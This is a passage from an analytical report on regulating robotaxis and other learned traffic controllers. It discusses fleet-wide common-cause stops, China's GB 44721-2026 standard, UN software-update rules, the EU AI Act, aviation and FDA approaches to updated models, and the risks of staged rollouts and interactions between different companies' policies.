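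They also give a rough idea of how often such events happen. Apollo Go began driverless service in Wuhan in August 2022, according to *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026), a commentary on a business news platform. If this was the only fleet-wide stop in the roughly 32,000 hours since then, the estimated rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 30 times the figure in the example above. With only one event, the plausible range is wide, from just under one per million hours to nearly two per ten thousand. Baidu's fleet has covered more than 220 million driverless kilometres across all its cities, but that distance does little to narrow the range.

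### China's pause and its national standard

China stopped issuing new permits for automated driving on 29 April. The pause covered larger fleets, new pilot schemes and new city services, according to *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension* (Miller, 2026), an article on an investment website. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that permits were available again by 23 July. Tessier (2026) says in *Robotaxis en Chine* that the resumption was gradual, and that Momenta, a Chinese developer of driving software, obtained a licence for tests in Shenzhen.

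Apollo Go returned to three outer districts of Wuhan at the beginning of August, four months after closing there. Users could complete rides in one district, while in another the app accepted requests but found no cars. The company avoided the crowded centre, which reduces the harm another mass stop could do, whatever its cause.

The industry ministry was finishing a compulsory safety standard for automated driving. According to 王, the draft it released in June allows remote assistance, but the driving system should not depend on it to drive. If communications become unstable or the remote service fails, the car must respond reasonably by itself, for example by making a safe stop.

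央视新闻, the state broadcaster's news service, reports in *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) that the authorities approved the draft standard on 30 July as GB 44721-2026 and plan to apply it from 1 July 2027. It covers cars, buses and trucks that drive themselves under some or most conditions. Inspectors will examine the manufacturer's organisation and its safety file, and an independent laboratory will run tests in simulation, on a track and on the road. The report mentions rules on when a vehicle must begin its minimal-risk response and how to carry it out, but does not repeat the passage about lost communications.

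If the final text keeps that passage, it will address the most likely weakness in Wuhan, dependence on a remote connection. It may still permit the same outcome, because a hundred cars that lose the same link could each stop in their lane without remote help. A laboratory that tests one vehicle would pass it, unless the test also checks where the vehicle stops and how many others would stop with it.

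### Stopping one car and stopping a hundred

A single car that cannot continue should usually stop. Stopping removes most of the car's own energy from any collision, and other drivers can go around it. This assumes that the road has room for the stopped car and that help is available, and both assumptions are less likely to hold as more cars stop.

Consider a district with 1,000 street blocks and an ambulance whose route covers 20 of them. One car stalled on a random block has a 2 per cent chance of being on the route. With 100 cars stalled at random, the chance that at least one is on the route is

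$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

A detour around one stalled car will probably meet another. Real cars also cluster at busy junctions, where two stalled side by side may close a street that one would leave partly open. Recovery also takes longer when many cars stall. If a crew needs half an hour per car, ten crews need five hours to clear a hundred.

A company can reasonably reply that letting a hundred cars drive on with a faulty system might be worse, since they could kill someone. The police in Wuhan reported no injuries caused by the stopped cars, and neither did Waymo or the city in their San Francisco filings. Most of Waymo's cars were moving again without anyone touching them. For a short fault on a quiet evening, the caution may well be worth the delay.

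Many of a fleet's cars will tend to stop at once during emergencies, because an earthquake, flood or large fire can cut power and mobile networks while people are trying to leave. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco blackout disabled mobile networks as well as traffic signals. The UN rules on mitigated risk conditions and on disrupting traffic apply to each vehicle separately. A fleet-level requirement could limit how many cars may block a district's main roads at once, and for how long, after any one service fails.

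### Common-cause analysis and dissimilar backups

When aircraft engineers multiply two failure probabilities in a safety calculation, they must justify assuming that the failures are independent. They look for causes the failures could share, including events that could damage equipment in the same part of the aircraft, outside hazards such as fire or a burst tyre, and common mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance.

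The DC-10 airliner illustrates the first of these checks. It had three separate hydraulic systems, and the chance that all three would fail independently was negligible. In 1989, the tail engine of one DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the damage drained all three systems, whose pipes ran close together in the tail.

Aircraft designers guard against shared design errors by using dissimilar backups. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight control computer from different manufacturers, with different processors and software. The Boeing 777 uses three kinds of processor in each of its main flight computers. If a design error disables one kind, another can still fly the aircraft. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it needs a backup that can keep it flying, whereas robotaxi designers have been able to treat stopping as the backup.

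Controllers with different designs do not necessarily fail independently. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because the programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult. Two neural networks with different designs could also fail on the same cases if they were trained on the same recordings or in the same simulator.

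The same analysis would suit a robotaxi fleet, with the city as the aircraft.

| What the cars share | What could stop many of them | A dissimilar backup |
|---|---|---|
| The learned policy | A situation missing from training | A simpler program, separately developed, that can reach the kerb |
| Remote staff | More requests than they can answer | A rule for dark signals that needs no confirmation |
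| Mobile network and servers | A lost connection | Stopping places stored in the car |
| The hotline for responders | Every agent is busy | A release that lets a firefighter move the car without calling |

Most of these backups are much easier to verify than the policy. An examiner can disconnect a test car from the network and watch where it stops, or overload the remote staff in an exercise and count the cars left standing. Such tests measure the consequences of a shared failure directly, without the centuries of observation needed to learn how often one happens.

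A company could go further and run two different policies, each in half of its fleet, so that a flaw in one would stop at most half the cars. The cars would still share the network and the staff. The company would also have less evidence about each policy, because each would drive half the miles, and the upper limit that the rule of three gives for its failure rate would double. Cars running different policies would meet every day and could block each other, as two companies' cars do at the narrow passage, so the company would have to test the policies together as well as separately.

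## Approving a controller that is updated or keeps learning

A robotaxi company that updates its cars a few at a time runs two policies at once until every car has the new one. Approval rules mostly address the new policy by itself, and their requirements depend on how the controller changes.

The company may retrain the policy, freeze it again and release it as a new version. It may instead let each car adjust a few settings within limits that an authority has already accepted, such as a following gap of 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. Or the controller may keep training itself in traffic, so the authority examining it does not know how it will behave a year later.

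| Rules | New frozen version | Adjustment within approved limits | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules for automated vehicles | The maker revalidates it, and goes back to the authority if the change affects the approval | No specific provision yet | A UN working paper assumes that it does not happen |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk road signals | New assessment if the modification is substantial | No new assessment if the supplier planned the change and documented it | Permitted, with a duty to control feedback loops |
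| EASA and ED-324 | New evidence for the changed model | No separate category for trained models | Outside the current guidance and the draft standard |
| FAA | Safety assurance for each version | No separate category for trained models | A research topic |

### Software updates to road vehicles

UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, governs software updates to vehicles. It requires an authority to audit and certify how a company manages updates before the company can update its robotaxis. The certificate lasts at most three years before it needs extending (Intecs Solutions, 2021).

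After company A retrains its policy, it uses an identifier called an RXSWIN to find the approvals that the new software could affect. GlobalAutoRegs' *Clarification of RXSWIN format* explains that an RXSWIN represents the software relevant to one UN regulation. According to itemis, a software vendor, the company then assesses whether the update affects the existing approval or requires an extension. If it does neither, the company can release the update without asking the authority.

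That assessment is harder for a learned policy. When an engineer changes ten lines of hand-written code, a reviewer can list the functions that use them. Retraining may change every parameter in a network, so the company has to compare how the two versions behave in tests. The regulation requires a new identifier (RXSWIN) only when an update leads to an extension or a new approval, so two cars with the same RXSWIN may drive differently, and outsiders can learn little from it.

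Regulation 156 also requires that a car be able to restore its earlier software, or reach a safe state, if an installation fails or is interrupted. This protects against a connection lost halfway through a download, but not against an update that installs correctly and makes the car drive worse.

A UN working paper on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, applies these rules to trained models. It states that in regulated systems "learning does not occur as incremental training in the field". Retraining creates a new version that the manufacturer must validate, verify and assess again before a controlled release under Regulation 156. The paper does not yet have formal status, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN group on AI plans to submit its reference document as a formal working document in June 2027.

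Regulation 185 also requires the company to maintain a safety case. If a new policy brakes later than the old one, the company should revise any claim that depended on early braking. The drafting history suggests that the regulation leaves the release procedure largely to general update rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists provisions on software updates that the UK supplied in October 2025. In November, the UK proposed deleting a separate paragraph on validating updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, that paragraph should have been deleted when the group approved the October text.

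Regulators have not yet decided how much a policy may change before the authority must review it again. The GlobalAutoRegs list of work for the regulation's second phase includes "System updates and thresholds" but gives no proposed figure. A threshold based on the number of changed parameters would be useless, since nearly every retraining would exceed it. One based on behaviour would make more sense, such as the share of standard scenarios in which the new version yields where the old one went first.

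### Adjustment within approved limits

The second-phase list in GlobalAutoRegs also includes "software parameter adaptation", again without a definition. Aviation has a precedent for approving a range of settings in advance. Under DO-178C, a developer can keep certain settings in a separate file and verify that the program works for every permitted value. The developer can then change the file later without verifying the whole program again.

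Approving a safe range for each setting in advance works for a handful of settings with known effects. It does not work for a neural network's weights, because no test can cover every combination of thousands of weights, and an individual weight has no meaning that would suggest a safe range.

Even for one setting, the authority has to choose the limits with other vehicles in mind. In the cruise control model described earlier, with both correction strengths at 0.2, a single car is stable at any following gap between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds. A line of such cars damps a disturbance only if the gap is at least about 2.3 seconds. An examiner who tested one car at both ends of the range would approve the range, although most of it makes traffic waves grow. Raising the lower limit to 2.35 seconds would solve the problem but reduce road capacity somewhat.

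### The Dutch proposal for an AI management system

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities examine a company's system for managing AI, which would build on the existing management systems for safety, cyber security and software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the new system would cover data, model development, verification and validation, change control, and monitoring in operation. It would draw on ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for managing AI in an organisation. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to re-approve model updates.

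The practical case for the Dutch proposal is strong. If five companies each release a new version every month, an authority that examines every release must read 60 safety arguments a year, and may not read any of them properly. Regulation 156 already lets a company with an audited process release updates that do not affect its approval. The proposal would extend that permission to retrained models.

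But an audit of the process shows only that the company tests its models sensibly. Suppose company A tests every new version against its previous one and never against company B's cars. The auditor could find that A followed its procedures perfectly, and A's and B's cars could still block each other in the street. An authority that adopts the Dutch approach would need to specify some tests that every company's process must include, though the proposal is partly designed to avoid specifying tests.

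Getting countries to recognize one another's certificates would also be difficult. According to GlobalAutoRegs, several UN delegates opposed automatic acceptance of other countries' management system certificates. Industry bodies have separately complained that a proposal on which authority issues these certificates could lead to double or triple approvals of the same system. A fourth management system would add another certificate to these disputes.

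### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk traffic signal system must repeat its conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the supplier did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

A signal supplier could therefore state in its initial documentation that it will retrain 40 signals every three months on recent traffic counts, keep the order of the green phases, and release the result only if simulated waiting times stay below a set limit. A release within that plan would not be a substantial modification. If the supplier then added a reward for giving buses priority, it would probably need a new assessment, because the plan did not mention buses and the change could affect how long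 everyone else waits.

Article 43 explicitly makes the same allowance for systems that continue to learn in service. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the supplier determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Suppliers of road traffic systems assess themselves, so nobody outside the company has to agree that the description is narrow enough. A plan to "improve traffic flow using operational data" would cover almost any change, and a market surveillance authority might not see the plan until something had gone wrong.

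Signals installed before the Act's requirements apply in December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly. The Act's recitals treat a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so a major retraining could end the exemption.

Article 15 requires the supplier of a system that keeps learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for later operation. The signal controller described earlier, which draws more cars to the main street by giving it more green time, would create such a feedback loop if it kept learning from the resulting traffic counts. The wording fits this case only loosely, because a supplier could deny that favouring the longer queue is a bias.

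Article 72, a less noticed provision, comes closer to addressing the problem of several controllers. It requires suppliers to monitor high-risk systems after sale and, where relevant, to include "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". A traffic signal supplier would find it hard to argue that robotaxis are irrelevant in a city with a thousand of them, but the article gives it no right of access to the robotaxi companies' software.

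### Learning in service in aviation

EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning covers "only an initial set of AI/ML techniques". Its assurance process ends with a frozen model, so it does not cover a controller that changes its own parameters in flight. The draft Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, but this concerns how a developer trains a policy, which can then be frozen like any other. The first issue of ED-324 also excludes controllers that learn in flight, because it covers only supervised, offline learning.

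The FAA still treats the assurance of learning AI as a research topic. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems*, a paper from the University of the Witwatersrand, notes that the FAA's roadmap adds oversight of these systems through "runtime monitoring and continued operational safety evaluation". Neither is yet a procedure an applicant could follow to get approval. The paper finds that practical guidance for the period after deployment is vague or leaves the matter to developers and operators.

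Aviation has a well-established process for approving a new frozen version. The holder of a design approval classifies each change as minor or major, depending on whether it appreciably affects airworthiness, and a major change needs closer scrutiny. A retrained spacing controller would be hard to classify as minor. Its developer would have to show again that the model performs well, even if the surrounding software had not changed.

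### Approving a plan for future changes

Medical regulators have tried an option between approving every version and approving only the company. In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

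A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended modifications specifically enough for the manufacturer to verify them. The second, the modification protocol, sets out the data, retraining method, tests and pass criteria, and explains how the manufacturer will release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The manufacturer cannot use the plan to release a version that fails the pass criteria or a change that the plan does not include.

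A robotaxi company's plan might let it retrain its policy for detecting road cones, provided that, in a fixed set of tests, the car never brakes later for pedestrians than it did before retraining. Such a plan would be better than the AI Act's arrangement for road signals in one important respect, because the regulator would read it before anyone relied on it. It would also be more specific than a management system certificate.

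The analogy with medical software is weaker for vehicles that share a road. When one company updates its robotaxis, other companies' cars meet different traffic, whereas a hospital that updates its software for reading chest scans doesn't change the scans at the next hospital. A plan for a traffic controller would therefore need to list the other policies the company will test each version against, and specify what happens when one of those policies changes.

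### What joint training adds

A change to company A's policy can lower the performance of company B's policy even if B's software stays the same. Under Regulation 156, a change to the vehicle's own software triggers the assessment, so B would have nothing to assess. Drift monitoring, which compares the data a model receives in service with its training data, might alert B that other cars had begun to behave differently, but only after B's cars had encountered them.

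Suppose five companies operate in a city and each has three versions of its policy on the road. That makes 15 policies. Counting each policy with itself, the number of pairings is

$$\frac{15 \times 16}{2} = 120.$$

If one company replaces its oldest version, the number of policies stays at 15, but the new version creates 15 new pairings, one with each of the 14 other policies and one with itself. Monthly releases by all five companies would create 60 × 15 = 900 new pairings a year. Limiting each company to two versions at a time would reduce the total number of pairings from 120 to 55.

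Versions from the same company can also clash. At the narrow passage described earlier, company B's cars let the car from the south go first. If retraining reverses this order, an old car from the south and a new car from the north will both enter. Each version works with copies of itself, so B would miss the problem if it tested the old and new versions separately.

A staged release guarantees encounters between the old and new versions of a controller. If the two versions are mixed at random and a share p of the fleet has the new one, a proportion 2p(1 − p) of encounters within the fleet involve both.

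| Share of cars updated | Old meets old | Old meets new | New meets new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.01% | 1.98% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The early stages of a rollout are good at revealing faults in a single car but poor at revealing those that appear only when several updated cars interact. When 10 per cent of cars have the update, only one encounter in a hundred is between two updated cars. A policy that causes jams when cars running it meet each other could pass that stage easily and fail when the company updates every car.

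Releasing a new version to every car at once avoids a mixture of versions but exposes the whole fleet to any error. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike had not released that type of update in stages, but began doing so afterwards. A similar update to a robotaxi fleet could cause a common-cause failure across all its cars.

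Learning in service removes the versions altogether, and with them any list of pairings to test. Suppose each car sets its following gap 5 per cent below the average of the cars around it, because it has learned that shorter gaps discourage other drivers from cutting in. Among human drivers who keep 2.5 seconds, it settles at about 2.4 seconds, which still damps disturbances in the model above. Among copies of itself, every adjustment lowers the average for the next. After ten rounds the gap is

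$$2.5 \times 0.95^{10} \approx 1.5 \text{ seconds},$$

and the line of cars amplifies disturbances. Tests of one learning car in human traffic would never reveal this.

### Comparing the remedies

Companies could test each new version against a library of other companies' policies before release. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 takes 3,000 encounters without a failure for each pairing. For 15 new pairings, that is 45,000 runs, which are easy to complete on a modern simulator. Testing groups of three would raise the number to 360,000, since each new version belongs to 120 such groups.

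The evidence for this remedy comes mostly from the Hanabi and drone-racing experiments described earlier. Drone traffic services already share automated tests across companies, though those tests check messages rather than policies. Robotaxi companies would be reluctant to hand over their software, so a neutral laboratory might have to run the software in sealed form. A UN task force on sharing scenario information plans to hold its first meeting on 17 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Shared scenarios would help, but they would not include the other companies' policies.

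Staged release has been used the longest in practice, mainly for ordinary software. It needs a stopping rule written beforehand, such as withdrawing the version if blocked-lane incidents exceed twice their usual rate. The rule has to use frequent events. Ten cars that each drive 200 miles a day cover 14,000 miles in a week, far too few to estimate the rate of serious injuries. To find faults in how updated cars interact, the company could give the new version to every car in one district rather than to some cars across the whole city. Updated cars would then meet each other often, and a failure would stay mostly within that district.

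Bounded adaptation offers the strongest guarantee when engineers know which quantity to limit. The mask on the Interstate 24 speed signs enforced its 10 mph rule in simulation regardless of the policy's output, and a minimum following gap would keep the gaps in the example from shrinking indefinitely. But bounded adaptation doesn't prevent habits that nobody has thought to forbid, such as a convention about who goes first at a narrow passage.

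Re-approval triggers have the least direct evidence. Existing triggers concern a product's compliance or purpose, and no road authority appears to have published a numerical trigger based on how a policy behaves towards others. Such a trigger would still help decide which updates need the expensive tests. A new version that yields in the same places as the old one could be approved quickly, while one that changes who goes first in many encounters would have to go through every test in the library. When company A makes a change that large, company B should also have to repeat some tests.

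### When approval delays a safety fix

All of these remedies take time, and cars with a known fault may stay on the road in the meantime. In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes because both misjudged how it would move while being towed. Under American self-certification, Waymo could update its fleet without waiting for approval. It began nine days after the crashes and finished in about three weeks.

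Safety updates in aviation can take years to reach aircraft. Version 7.1 of TCAS, the airborne collision-avoidance system, made it better at reversing its advice when one crew does not follow it, as happened before the 2002 collision over Überlingen. The standard appeared in 2008, and European law gave existing airliners until December 2015 to install the new version.

Whether an update should wait for review depends partly on what it fixes. Suppose a fault injures one person every two weeks, so a four-week review of the fix would allow two more injuries. Suppose also that one update in 20 contains a new fault that would injure ten people before the company withdrew it, and that the review catches half of these faults. On average, the review prevents 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25 injuries, fewer than the two that the delay allows. For an update that only shortens journeys, waiting injures nobody,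 so the same review is worth doing.

The company could also suspend the service until the review ends, much as US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. Suspending robotaxis is less obviously safe, because passengers would travel with human drivers instead, and Waymo's record suggests that those drivers cause more injuries.

A fix released quickly may not work. In late 2025, Waymo updated its cars to stop them from passing school buses that were letting children on or off, but the Austin school district reported further violations after the update. A fast route for urgent fixes should therefore require the company to test whether the update corrects the specific fault and report the results soon after release.

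Exempting fixes that only make the cars more cautious would be risky. In the San Francisco blackout, a precaution of this kind left Waymo's cars waiting for remote staff. Before releasing such a fix, a company could simulate a few hundred of its cars applying it at the same time, which would take hours rather than weeks.
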